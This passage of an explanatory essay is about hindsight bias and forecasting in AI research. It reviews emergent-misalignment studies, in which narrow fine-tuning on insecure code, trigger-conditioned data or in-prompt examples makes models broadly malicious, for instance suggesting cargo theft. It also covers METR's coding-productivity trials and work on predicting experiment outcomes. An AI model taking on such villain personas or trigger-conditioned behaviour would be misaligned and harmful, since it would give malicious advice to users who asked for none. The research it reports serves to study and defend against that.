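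Other reactions were more careful. The commenter Teortaxes had "totally" not expected the result, but did not find it surprising in retrospect. Teortaxes would have predicted a general loss of ability and some narrow hacking habits, such as offering to break into systems when asked to analyse code. Teortaxes remembered expecting something else and still felt that the outcome made sense, which fits Blank and colleagues' view that the parts of hindsight bias are partly independent. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also said he would not have predicted the outcome. thezvi explained the result but admitted not having predicted it, so this was a post-hoc explanation without hindsight rationalization.

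### Who had reason to expect it?

Some people in AI safety have long argued that training generalizes in odd ways that developers can neither foresee nor control, and they saw emergent misalignment as another example. The commentator Colin Fraser claimed that he had predicted the result but was surprised by it anyway. According to thezvi, Fraser's actual prediction was that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. That prediction was correct, and it deserves credit because people commonly assume that narrow training has narrow effects.

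This view gave little probability to this particular outcome because it allowed for so many others, including gibberish, flattery and lost arithmetic skills. In that respect it resembled the vague theory that a benchmark score would "improve somewhat". People who hold this view also often expected failures to be alien and hard to interpret, but the insecure-code model talked like a cartoon villain. They can fairly reply that they never claimed to know the details, and that the lesson is to expect the next surprise to look different. But this is a forecast that surprises will occur, and it would have fitted just as well if training on *secure* code had made the model malicious.

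A second view holds that a chatbot's personality is one of many characters the model can play. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from across the internet, which teaches it to imitate all kinds of writers and fictional people. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant, but further fine-tuning can change which character it plays. A user called Roon said that emergent misalignment was unsurprising for this reason, though it was surprising how far the effect spread from bad code alone.

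This view predates the paper. Writers had described language models as simulators of characters since 2022, and more than a year before the paper one of them warned that models keep all the deceit and malice they have learned from human text, which later training could bring out. That warning was about training that rewards a model for successfully manipulating people, which differs from training it to leave security holes in code.

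The persona view makes human-looking malice more likely than random damage, but it is hard to know in advance which character the training would bring out. Someone who keeps supplying insecure code without comment might be a saboteur, an internet troll, a spy who behaves well everywhere else, a careless programmer or a teacher preparing exercises. Only the saboteur and the troll would be likely to give malicious answers to questions about boredom or dinner parties. A person who considered all five equally likely would have given broad malice a 40% probability, an excellent forecast given how surprised the surveyed researchers were. There is no sign that anyone made this forecast, and Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalization.

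thezvi considered one more candidate, a 2024 paper showing that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal activity, so that blocking this direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. That finding is compatible with emergent misalignment but doesn't predict it. The insecure-code model still refuses most harmful requests, yet volunteers harmful advice to people who asked for nothing of the kind.

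### What an explanation has to cover

Evans also replied to Will that the paper contained many findings and that a good theory should explain most of them. The team had run control experiments to find out which features of the training data mattered. In an April talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) went through these experiments and added some newer results. The table compares the results with Will's explanation, that training a model to harm people in one area makes it harmful in others.

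| What the team trained the model on | What happened | Does Will's explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of code without the security holes | No misalignment | Yes |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a good reason, such as a security class | Almost no misalignment | Yes, since nobody is deceived |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Almost no misalignment on the same questions | No, since this also trains the model to cause harm |
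| Number sequences containing 666, 911 and similar | Misalignment, when questions resemble the training format | No, since the numbers harm nobody |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears | Misalignment only when the trigger appears | Not clear |

Two of these results count against Will's explanation, though it sounds sufficient to someone who knows only the headline result. Evans has since given some evidence for it. He told 80,000 Hours that models Anthropic had trained to answer every request, for internal testing, unintentionally turned out somewhat misaligned. So training a model to assist with harm may sometimes cause broader misalignment.

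The second row of the table also needs a qualification. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three ways of preventing the effect: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. All three could make a model look well behaved on standard questions while leaving it misaligned in contexts that resembled the original training. Evans says that giving a legitimate reason for insecure code still has a dramatic effect, but that the same complication applies. The misalignment therefore doesn't quite disappear in that case, and an explanation that says it does is inaccurate.

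Earlier work suggested that a small amount of good data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the misalignment in one Qwen model and found that about 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to remove it, even when the researchers tried to bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further bad data could misalign the model again. A hindsight explanation of why good behaviour returns so easily would have been wrong, because the effect was largely due to answer length.

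### Explanations that made new predictions

Several explanations of emergent misalignment fit the original findings, so the useful way to compare them is by what each implied about experiments nobody had run yet.

Fraser suggested that fine-tuning had reversed some of what OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to do, and that the reversal had spread to its other training. If so, a base model, which has been through pretraining but hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant, should not show the effect, because it has no such training to reverse. Fraser proposed testing this. thezvi called the test the top priority and reported a forecast from Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, that gave an 85% chance that the effect would appear in a base model. In April 2025 Evans announced that it did, and that base models were even more misaligned than assistants under the same test. The test used questions formatted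 as coding prompts, because base models otherwise replied only in code. Fraser's prediction was wrong, but because it was testable, one experiment was enough to show that reversed assistant training can't be the whole explanation.

thezvi preferred the idea that the model had learned to violate norms in general. This accounts for the security class, where writing insecure code is the right thing to do, and for the sinister numbers. It also suggested that more capable models would show the effect more strongly, because they would recognize more readily what the examples had in common. Janus made a similar prediction. GPT-4.1, a newer model, did give substantially more misaligned answers than GPT-4o. The pattern is less tidy than that success suggests, since other datasets, such as bad medical advice, produce emergent misalignment in weak models too. Moreover, a persona account also leads one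 to expect stronger effects in models that understand the code better, so the result can't decide between them.

The persona account implies that the relevant characters exist inside the model before fine-tuning. Researchers have tested this by intervening on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the activations of a model before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) likewise raised and lowered misalignment in four models by adjusting single internal features, and traced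 these features to web texts about villains and domination. These interventions could have failed, so their success supports the persona account much better than its ability to explain the original result does.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning switches a model wholesale to an evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Rewriting the training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. The correlation is somewhat inflated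 because it comes from the best layer of each network, but the relationship held across many layers.

These findings are a problem for the claim that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a villain who is equally bad on every subject. They are less of a problem for Evans's version, in which the model moves between the old assistant and several worse characters. But if this version can't be used to predict when each character will appear, it will fit any pattern of good and bad answers, and the distance measure will be the better guide. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also keeps the shift towards darker characters but argues that it is only part of what happens.

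Evans has also argued that fine-tuning should produce general malice more easily than narrow malice because general malice is simpler. A generally malicious assistant resembles many people and characters in the pretraining data, while one that sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest resembles almost nobody. This argument needs a separate measure of simplicity, because otherwise "simple" could become a label for whatever the model ends up learning. Soligo and colleagues supplied something close to one in 2026. They trained narrow misbehaviour by penalizing the model for departing from its original outputs, but the general version fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance.

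In the 2025 talk, Evans had added that nothing in the training data pushes the model to stay good elsewhere. This implies that mixing in good examples should confine the bad behaviour. It does, but not strictly to the topic of the bad examples. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with seafood included something poisonous. The model then gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

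By 2026, researchers could predict parts of the effect numerically. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) predicted a model's alignment scores on different questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, 2026) found that the rate of unsafe answers within the training subject predicts the rate in other subjects. When they fitted this relationship on some models and applied it to one they had left out, the median R² for unsafe behaviour was 0.67, where 1 is perfect prediction. Li and colleagues call emergent misalignment "expected" generalization. That is reasonable given their measurements, but it does not mean that anyone without those measurements should have expected the result in February 2025.

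### Misalignment from examples in a prompt

Emergent misalignment can occur without fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put examples of bad answers in the prompt and then asked about something unrelated. The original team had tried this on GPT-4o with up to 256 examples of insecure code and found no misalignment. Afonin and colleagues used other material, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and found misalignment in all four model families they tested. With 16 examples, up to 24% of answers were misaligned. Even examples of common misconceptions, such as the belief that red angers bulls, could cause misalignment.

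Afonin and colleagues considered two explanations. The examples might change what a model treats as harmful, or the model might register the harm but follow the pattern anyway. The written reasoning before misaligned answers favours the second explanation, because 67% of the samples mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. They therefore proposed that two trained tendencies conflict, one towards safe answers and the other towards continuing the pattern in the prompt. If so, telling a model which to prioritize should raise or lower the misalignment rate. They tested this on four models, using 16 false but harmless examples.

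| Model | No added instruction | "Prioritize safety" | "Prioritize adhering to context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

Seven of the eight changes went in the predicted direction. The exception was Grok 4, which did not give misaligned answers more often when told to follow the context.

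Afonin and colleagues derived a prediction from their explanation that could have turned out false, which people who call a result obvious rarely do. Still, the test does little to distinguish their explanation from its rivals. Almost any theory implies that a model will give fewer harmful answers when told to prioritize safety. An advocate of the persona account would also expect more harmful answers after an instruction to follow the context, since the context displays an unreliable character. The experiment also doesn't settle what happened in the original case, because examples of insecure code again produced no misalignment in any model that Afonin and colleagues tried.

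Evans still favours explanations based on personas and simplicity. But in the interview, which Qureshi (2026) dates to June 30 and July 1, 2026, he said that there is no full explanation of emergent misalignment. Neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorized behaviours, so a model could in principle learn to write insecure code and stay helpful about everything else. Evans also could not fully explain why the same insecure code affects some models much more than others.

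## How are forecasts collected before a result is known, and what do they reveal?

Without dated forecasts, it was hard to check who had really expected emergent misalignment. A prediction survey collects such forecasts from a group. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran one in 2025 alongside a trial of AI coding tools, and the trial's result contradicted the average forecast of every group surveyed.

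### Setting up a prediction survey

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) argued in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers should collect predictions systematically. Scientists judge a new result partly by how surprising it is, yet they have no regular procedure for recording what people in the field believed before the study. In the talk *Forecasting Research Results*, Vivalt also expects forecasts to improve study design and reduce bias in decisions about which studies to publish. For example, a study that finds no effect can look dull, but it is informative if most researchers had forecast a large effect.

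These economists set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website for collecting such forecasts. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of "Obviousness" with Prediction Platforms* describes how it works. Researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and other researchers predict the results, sometimes joined by policymakers, practitioners or the public. The researchers running the study can leave the forecasts unread until their own data arrive, or read them beforehand and make sure to measure any outcome that forecasters are very uncertain about.

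DellaVigna and Pope found in *Predicting Experimental Results* that forecasters with more citations, a higher academic rank or a background in the relevant field were no more accurate than other academics. Experts as a group did better than non-experts, except at ranking treatments by effectiveness, and a selected group of non-experts outperformed the experts. It therefore makes sense to invite a broad group of forecasters. The team should also report how many people it invited and how many answered, because those who find the question easy may be more likely to reply.

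Forecasters need to know who took part in the study, what the researchers changed and how they measured the outcome, but the description must not hint at the result. METR's survey is a good example. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reprints its text. METR explained how it had recruited programmers, listed the projects they worked on, and gave the formula for the quantity it wanted people to predict. It illustrated the formula with tasks that took half as long with AI, equally long and twice as long, so the examples included both a speedup and a slowdown. It also told forecasters that the trial was still running and that METR did not know the result either. This is a strong safeguard, because researchers who know a result can give it away through the details they choose to mention.

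Questions about a specific event need decoys, like the invented outcomes in the emergent misalignment survey. For a numerical result, a scale that allows answers in either direction serves much the same purpose.

Researchers also have to choose between asking for probabilities and effect sizes. Someone who gives a 90% probability that AI will save time might expect to save two minutes or two hours. An effect size shows which, but the choice of scale can change the average. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to double programmers' speed and another expects it to halve their speed. The average of their forecasts is 1.25 times the normal speed, which means tasks take 20% less time. But if they forecast the change in time instead, the first would say 50% less and the second 100% more, which averages to 25% more time. A team should therefore decide how to combine the answers before seeing them.

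Payment can encourage people to think harder, but the formula matters. METR asked experts for the average time without AI divided by the average time with it, and for most of them the payment was:

payment = $50 × (1 − (true ratio − guess)²), or nothing if this is negative

About a third of the forecasters could earn up to $100 instead. A scoring rule is proper if people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that paying nothing instead of a negative amount makes this rule improper. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that the ratio will be 1 and a 40% chance that it will be 3. The forecaster's average estimate is 1.8, but answering 1.8 earns about $11 on average, while answering 1 earns $30. METR accepted the flaw to keep the rule simple.

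Finally, the survey has to close before any results leak. DellaVigna and Vivalt posted a survey about their own research on the platform, *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025), with a stated closing date of August 8, 2025. Its abstract described the data they were analysing and asked what is known about the accuracy of such forecasts, and respondents had to predict the answer.

### Scoring probabilities

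The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average the squares over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Lower is better.

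Before the team in the earlier example fine-tunes its model on commercial contracts, two colleagues, Ana and Ben, give probabilities for four possible outcomes.

| Possible outcome | Ana | Ben | Did it happen? | Ana's squared error | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic score rises | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Answers become longer | 60% | 90% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.01 |
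| The model refuses more requests | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The score on a history quiz falls | 60% | 95% | No | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.18** | **0.23** |

Both predicted three outcomes correctly and got the history quiz wrong. Ben's forecasts were closer on the first three, but he was nearly certain about the quiz, and that error outweighed his advantage. Overall, he did only slightly better than someone who always says 50%. Without the written numbers, colleagues would probably remember Ben as the one who had predicted the result, because he had been so sure that the arithmetic score would rise.

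The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters get the lowest expected error by reporting what they believe. If Ana believes an event is 70% likely, her expected squared error is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.30 if she says 100%. But four outcomes are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. If the history score had fallen, Ben would have scored 0.01 and Ana 0.13.

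### METR's trial of AI coding tools

METR wanted to know how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers on real work, so it recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

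| Who estimated the effect of AI | Average answer | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The developers, before each task | 24% less time | |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less time | 80% less to 82% more |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less time | 89% less to no change |
| The developers, after the trial | 20% less time | |
| **Measured result** | **19% more time** | |

The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were also slightly longer, judging by estimates the developers made before the assignment. METR used those estimates to correct for the difference in task length.

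The developers misjudged their own experience when they said after the trial that AI had saved them 20% of their time. This was not hindsight bias, because nobody had told them the result. It still matters here, because people often argue that a result was obvious by saying it matches their own experience. These developers had just spent many hours using the tools, and on average they were wrong about whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down.

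Their forecasts were wrong about how much time AI would save overall, but they were still somewhat informative about differences between tasks. Tasks they expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of about 0.6. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they had forecast the largest savings, and it slowed them down most where they had forecast the smallest savings.

### Was the slowdown unforeseeable?

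None of the 54 machine learning experts forecast a slowdown, but other people might have had good reasons to expect one. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI helped less experienced workers most, and METR had told forecasters that these developers were highly experienced. A forecaster who gave this evidence more weight could have predicted a small time saving, or none.

At least one economist did forecast a slowdown, of 82%. The direction was right, but the forecast was 63 percentage points from the result, slightly farther off than the average economist's. But on the scale METR used for payment, the same answer was much closer than average. It would have earned about $46, compared with about $20 for a forecast of a 38% saving. We can't tell from one answer whether this economist was unusually perceptive or just made an extreme guess. A record of several forecasts by the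 same person would be more useful.

Forecasters also tend to expect too much from treatments. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on the platform, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A disappointing result will therefore surprise most samples of experts, whatever the subject. DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. This would have only partly corrected the forecasts for METR's trial, because halving the machine learning experts' forecast would still have left a predicted time saving of 19%, when the tools actually slowed the work down.

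The wording may also have contributed. METR titled its instructions to the experts "Supplementary Information for METR AI speedup study survey" and called the quantity to predict the "speedup factor". This may lead readers to wonder how large the speedup is without asking whether there is one. A team could test the effect of such wording by giving a random half of forecasters a neutral version that asks how AI changes completion time. The wording probably doesn't explain everything, since the developers only estimated two completion times for each task and still expected AI to help.

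### Explaining the slowdown

METR's researchers were surprised too. They examined 20 possible causes, using interviews, surveys, subsets of the tasks and 143 hours of hand-labelled screen recordings. They found evidence for five causes and against six, and could not decide about the other nine.

The five likely causes were that developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers relied on. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, for example, and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. METR thought several other causes were unlikely, including cheating, outdated models and errors in the reported times. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where METR had forbidden it. The recordings also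 showed a slowdown of 25%, close to the 24% calculated from developers' own reports for the recorded tasks.

Most of the five causes explain why AI would help only a little, but not why it would slow developers down. Developers were free to ignore the tools, so anyone who noticed that AI was wasting time could have stopped using it. Over-optimism would explain why they didn't, since developers who believed AI was helping had no reason to stop. METR also left open the possibility that they accepted slower work because it felt easier. After the trial, 69% of them continued to use Cursor.

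Becker and colleagues call this evidence speculative and warn that the trial was too small to test so many causes separately. They describe the 20 factors as plausible a priori, but they investigated these factors because the result had surprised them, which makes the explanations post hoc. They say so openly and also report the explanations that failed.

Many people outside METR settled on a single cause. The programmer Simon Willison argued that the tools had a steep learning curve (Willison, 2025). More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before, and one of those who gained most from AI had the most experience with Cursor. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, this developer had used Cursor for more than 50 hours and worked 38% faster with AI, but this is only one person. Goedecke pointed out that METR had already looked for a learning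 curve and found no sign that developers improved during the trial, or that those who had used Cursor before did better.

Nate Rush, one of the paper's authors, replied to Willison that before the result, most outside reviewers' only worry about the developers' experience was whether they knew how to write prompts, and more than 90% of them did. People generally thought that Cursor was easy to pick up. The expert forecasters predicted large time savings even though METR had told them that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor. The true figure was 44%, so the error should have made them more cautious. The learning curve may still be part of the explanation, but hardly anyone treated it as a reason to expect a slowdown before the result was known.

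Rush also warned that a surprising result makes it easy to find one factor that resonates and conclude that it explains everything. Willison agreed but admitted to being unable to resist, and picked the developers' deep knowledge of their projects. METR has some evidence for this explanation, because the slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well. But if AI had saved 38% of their time, the same knowledge would have been a good explanation for that too, because developers who know a project well can tell the AI exactly what to change and quickly spot its mistakes.

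A reader of Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* gave a similar reason, saying that senior developers recognize poor output and keep asking for better. The reader said this matched their own experience, but described that experience as "overall a wash at best", which is closer to no effect than to a 19% slowdown. In a blog post about the trial, one developer reported seeing "plenty of 'I told you so'" as the news spread, although the result contradicted the developer's own recent experience. Some of the people saying it may well have been sceptical of AI tools for years, but someone can believe that people overrate the tools without predicting that they will slow experienced developers down.

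People can also use explanations to dismiss an unwelcome result. In the discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one person argued that when a clean study shows your own perception is wrong, it is one of the worst times to look for reasons to reject the study. Someone replied that explaining the result did not mean dismissing it, and that a slowdown on these tasks with these models was quite plausible. Both points are reasonable. An explanation that limits where a result applies is useful if it leads to a test in other conditions.

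### What happened when METR tried again

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the experiment's data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. The main problem was that more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

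The experiment had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial, and with AI they now took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, METR (2026) estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. The original estimate of a 19% slowdown was also imprecise, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

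Between 30% and 50% of developers also reported withholding some tasks from the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If the tasks on which AI helps most are left out, the measured time saving will be too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers now worked on other things while AI agents ran, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

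METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. The original paper had already warned against generalizing the slowdown to most developers, other kinds of projects or future models. The claim that AI generally slows down experienced programmers soon had only weak support.

The new estimates also bear on the explanations for the first result. The ten returning developers had more practice as well as better tools, so their improvement fits both Willison's learning curve and simple technical progress. If the explanation based on large, familiar projects is right, AI should have helped the new developers more, because they came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The estimated benefit was smaller for them than for the returning developers. This doesn't refute the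 explanation, because the intervals overlap heavily and the selection problems are serious, but people who found it obviously correct in July 2025 would probably have forecast the opposite order.

### Predictions about a mouse in a maze

Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have also invited forecasts of their results. In 2023 Alex Turner and two colleagues studied a neural network that moved a mouse through mazes to reach cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. They wanted to know what the network would do when the cheese was elsewhere, and how its internal calculations produced that behaviour.

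The team members had each recorded predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias. Before publishing the findings, Turner posted the questions online under the name TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, and asked readers to answer them in public before reading anyone else's answers. Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. Readers might have taken the team's decision to share its work as a sign of success, since researchers seldom announce methods that failed, so Turner asked them not to treat it as a clue.

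One question was whether the network had a single goal, several goals that different situations activate, or something stranger. Turner's team was interested in shard theory, which holds that training produces several goals of this kind. Three of the readers who gave a full set of probabilities put 60%, 20% and 15% on the several-goals option. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that the network pursued multiple context-dependent goals. If their conclusion is taken as the outcome, the three readers' squared errors on that option are 0.16, 0.64 and 0.72.

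But that score depends on accepting the team's own interpretation. One forecaster declined to give a number for several goals because it depended on the definition, and put 99% on something stranger. Another question was whether the team could "easily" edit the network to send the mouse to "a range of" destinations in at least 75% of mazes. Four readers gave probabilities between 7% and 75% that this was impossible. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, or sets of internal values, that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control the mouse by changing them. The announcement *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* adds that steering became harder farther from the path between the bottom-left and top-right corners. Because nobody had defined "easily" or "a range" beforehand, a forecaster on either side could claim to have been right.

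Turner had promised a later post with the answers. The series *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) contains four posts, but none is that post, and nobody appears to have published scores for the forecasts. Anyone can still check the forecasts, but most people won't do the work of scoring them.

Another weakness of the survey was that the team already had its first results when it invited forecasts. One early respondent had discussed those results with the team and tried to give the forecast they would have made without that information. The respondent said so, but Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that people are not good at ignoring what they know.

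The team's own predictions were useful even when they failed. The researchers had expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the fork in its path was farther from the top-right corner. Their first analysis showed the opposite, and they said they were confused instead of inventing a reason. A more careful analysis later suggested that the effect they would have been explaining was a statistical artifact.

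A reader of Turner's post suggested also recording conditional predictions, which state what to expect if an assumption is true and what to expect if it is false. The reader worried that someone who knows only that a prediction failed can explain the failure away and keep their favorite assumption. In METR's case, someone who believed in the learning curve could have written in advance that developers with 30 hours of practice would be faster with AI than beginners, and that finding no difference would count against the idea.

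## How predictable are machine learning experiments?

Calling a result obvious implies that a knowledgeable person would have predicted it. Experts wrongly predicted the result of METR's trial, but one error doesn't show how often they are right. Since 2025, several teams have measured success rates by asking people or language models to predict many machine learning results. Experts did no better than chance at predicting which of two methods from the same paper would perform better. Models now do much better than chance on some narrower questions, especially when they have records of similar experiments.

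### Which of two methods works better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters which of two research ideas would score higher. The two ideas might be ways of getting a chatbot past its safety training, compared on three benchmarks. The team took the ideas and results from conference papers, and paired only ideas tested in the same paper because different papers use different settings. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks, and the team dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Forecasters read a summary of each idea that left out its results.

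Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each question. The majority vote of each group of five was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the figure to 60%, but luck inflates that figure because the team identified the best experts by their scores on these same questions.

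Individual experts agreed with the majority vote 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, so the experts seem to have shared some opinions about what works. Those opinions were right about as often as a coin toss would be, which makes agreement among researchers weak evidence that they could have predicted a result.

Researchers may be better at predicting experiments in general than their chance-level accuracy on these pairs suggests. With only 45 questions, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from 35% to 63%. The pairs were also harder than most, since the AI system that Wen and colleagues built got 64.4% of them right but 77% of the full set of 1,585. Researchers also seldom publish a comparison if everyone knows how it will turn out, so the sample leaves out easy questions, such as whether a model trained on ten times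 as much text will have a lower loss. But if someone says it was obvious that one published method would beat another, 50% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that they would have predicted it, and they need evidence to claim more.

Some results are predictable, and experts may know which. *SciPredict* (2026) tested this in the natural sciences, where experts predicted about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly. They were right on 80% of the questions they had rated most predictable and on 5% of those they had rated least predictable. The language models in the study were much worse at telling which outcomes they could predict. The experts gave their ratings without knowing the answers, unlike people who call a result obvious after seeing it.

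Wen and colleagues also found that ordinary language models performed at chance. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% even with a tool for searching earlier papers. However, the team asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and marked the answer wrong if it changed. Guessing at random each time would score 25% under this rule. A model that answered 80% of the questions consistently and got 65% of those right would score 52%, so GPT-4.1 may have predicted results better than chance.

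Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs raised its accuracy to 77%. The team then tested the system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent about 100 hours each implementing. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### How much will a change help?

Picking a winner doesn't require predicting the size of the difference. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a data science website. The tasks included estimating taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Half of the prompts asked for a change that would improve the score, and half for a reasonable-looking change that would make it worse. The team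 ran each change once. Five models then predicted the new score from the code, the current score and the proposed change. After the team removed failed runs and unusable answers, 269 proposed changes remained. To compare tasks, the team divided each score change by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task.

The study summarizes each model's accuracy with two numbers, R² and slope. Suppose Ana and Ben predict the effects of four ideas, measured in these units.

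| Idea | Actual change | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second model | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Train for longer | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Remove rare words | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Use a smaller model | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Slope and R² describe the straight line that best fits a plot of predictions against actual changes. The slope is how much the line's predicted change rises for each unit of actual change. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect fit. Ana always predicts half the actual change, so her slope is 0.5 and her R² is 1. Anyone who knew this could double her predictions to make them perfect. Ben's slope is 1 because his errors don't trend up or down as the actual change increases, but his R² is only 0.5. He predicts the wrong direction for two ideas, and rescaling his predictions wouldn't correct that.

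The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49 and a slope of 0.61, and it predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and a slope of 0.21, and it predicted the right direction for 69%. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 on classifying dog breeds. One of the dog breed ideas was to penalize large weights ten times more strongly in the program's initial classifier. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 units, but it rose by 1.00.

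Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. For example, Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of about 1.2 units for an idea that raised the score by 2. Any honest forecaster with incomplete knowledge would show this pattern. If an idea is equally likely to add 2 units or nothing, the best single prediction is 1, which is too low whenever the idea works. If a forecaster's predictions are right on average, this slope equals R². The slope for Opus 5.5 (0.61) was higher than its R² (0.49), so its predictions were slightly too bold, and the actual changes averaged about 80% of what it predicted (0.49 divided by 0.61). Its main problem was missing information, and bolder predictions wouldn't have helped.

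The 82% is not comparable with the experts' 48.9%. Half of the prompts asked for ideas that would fail, which probably made good ideas easier to tell from bad ones than when researchers believe in both. The models also saw the exact code, and no people took part. The experiments were small and ran within minutes, so the results may not carry over to training large language models.

### How much of a result is luck?

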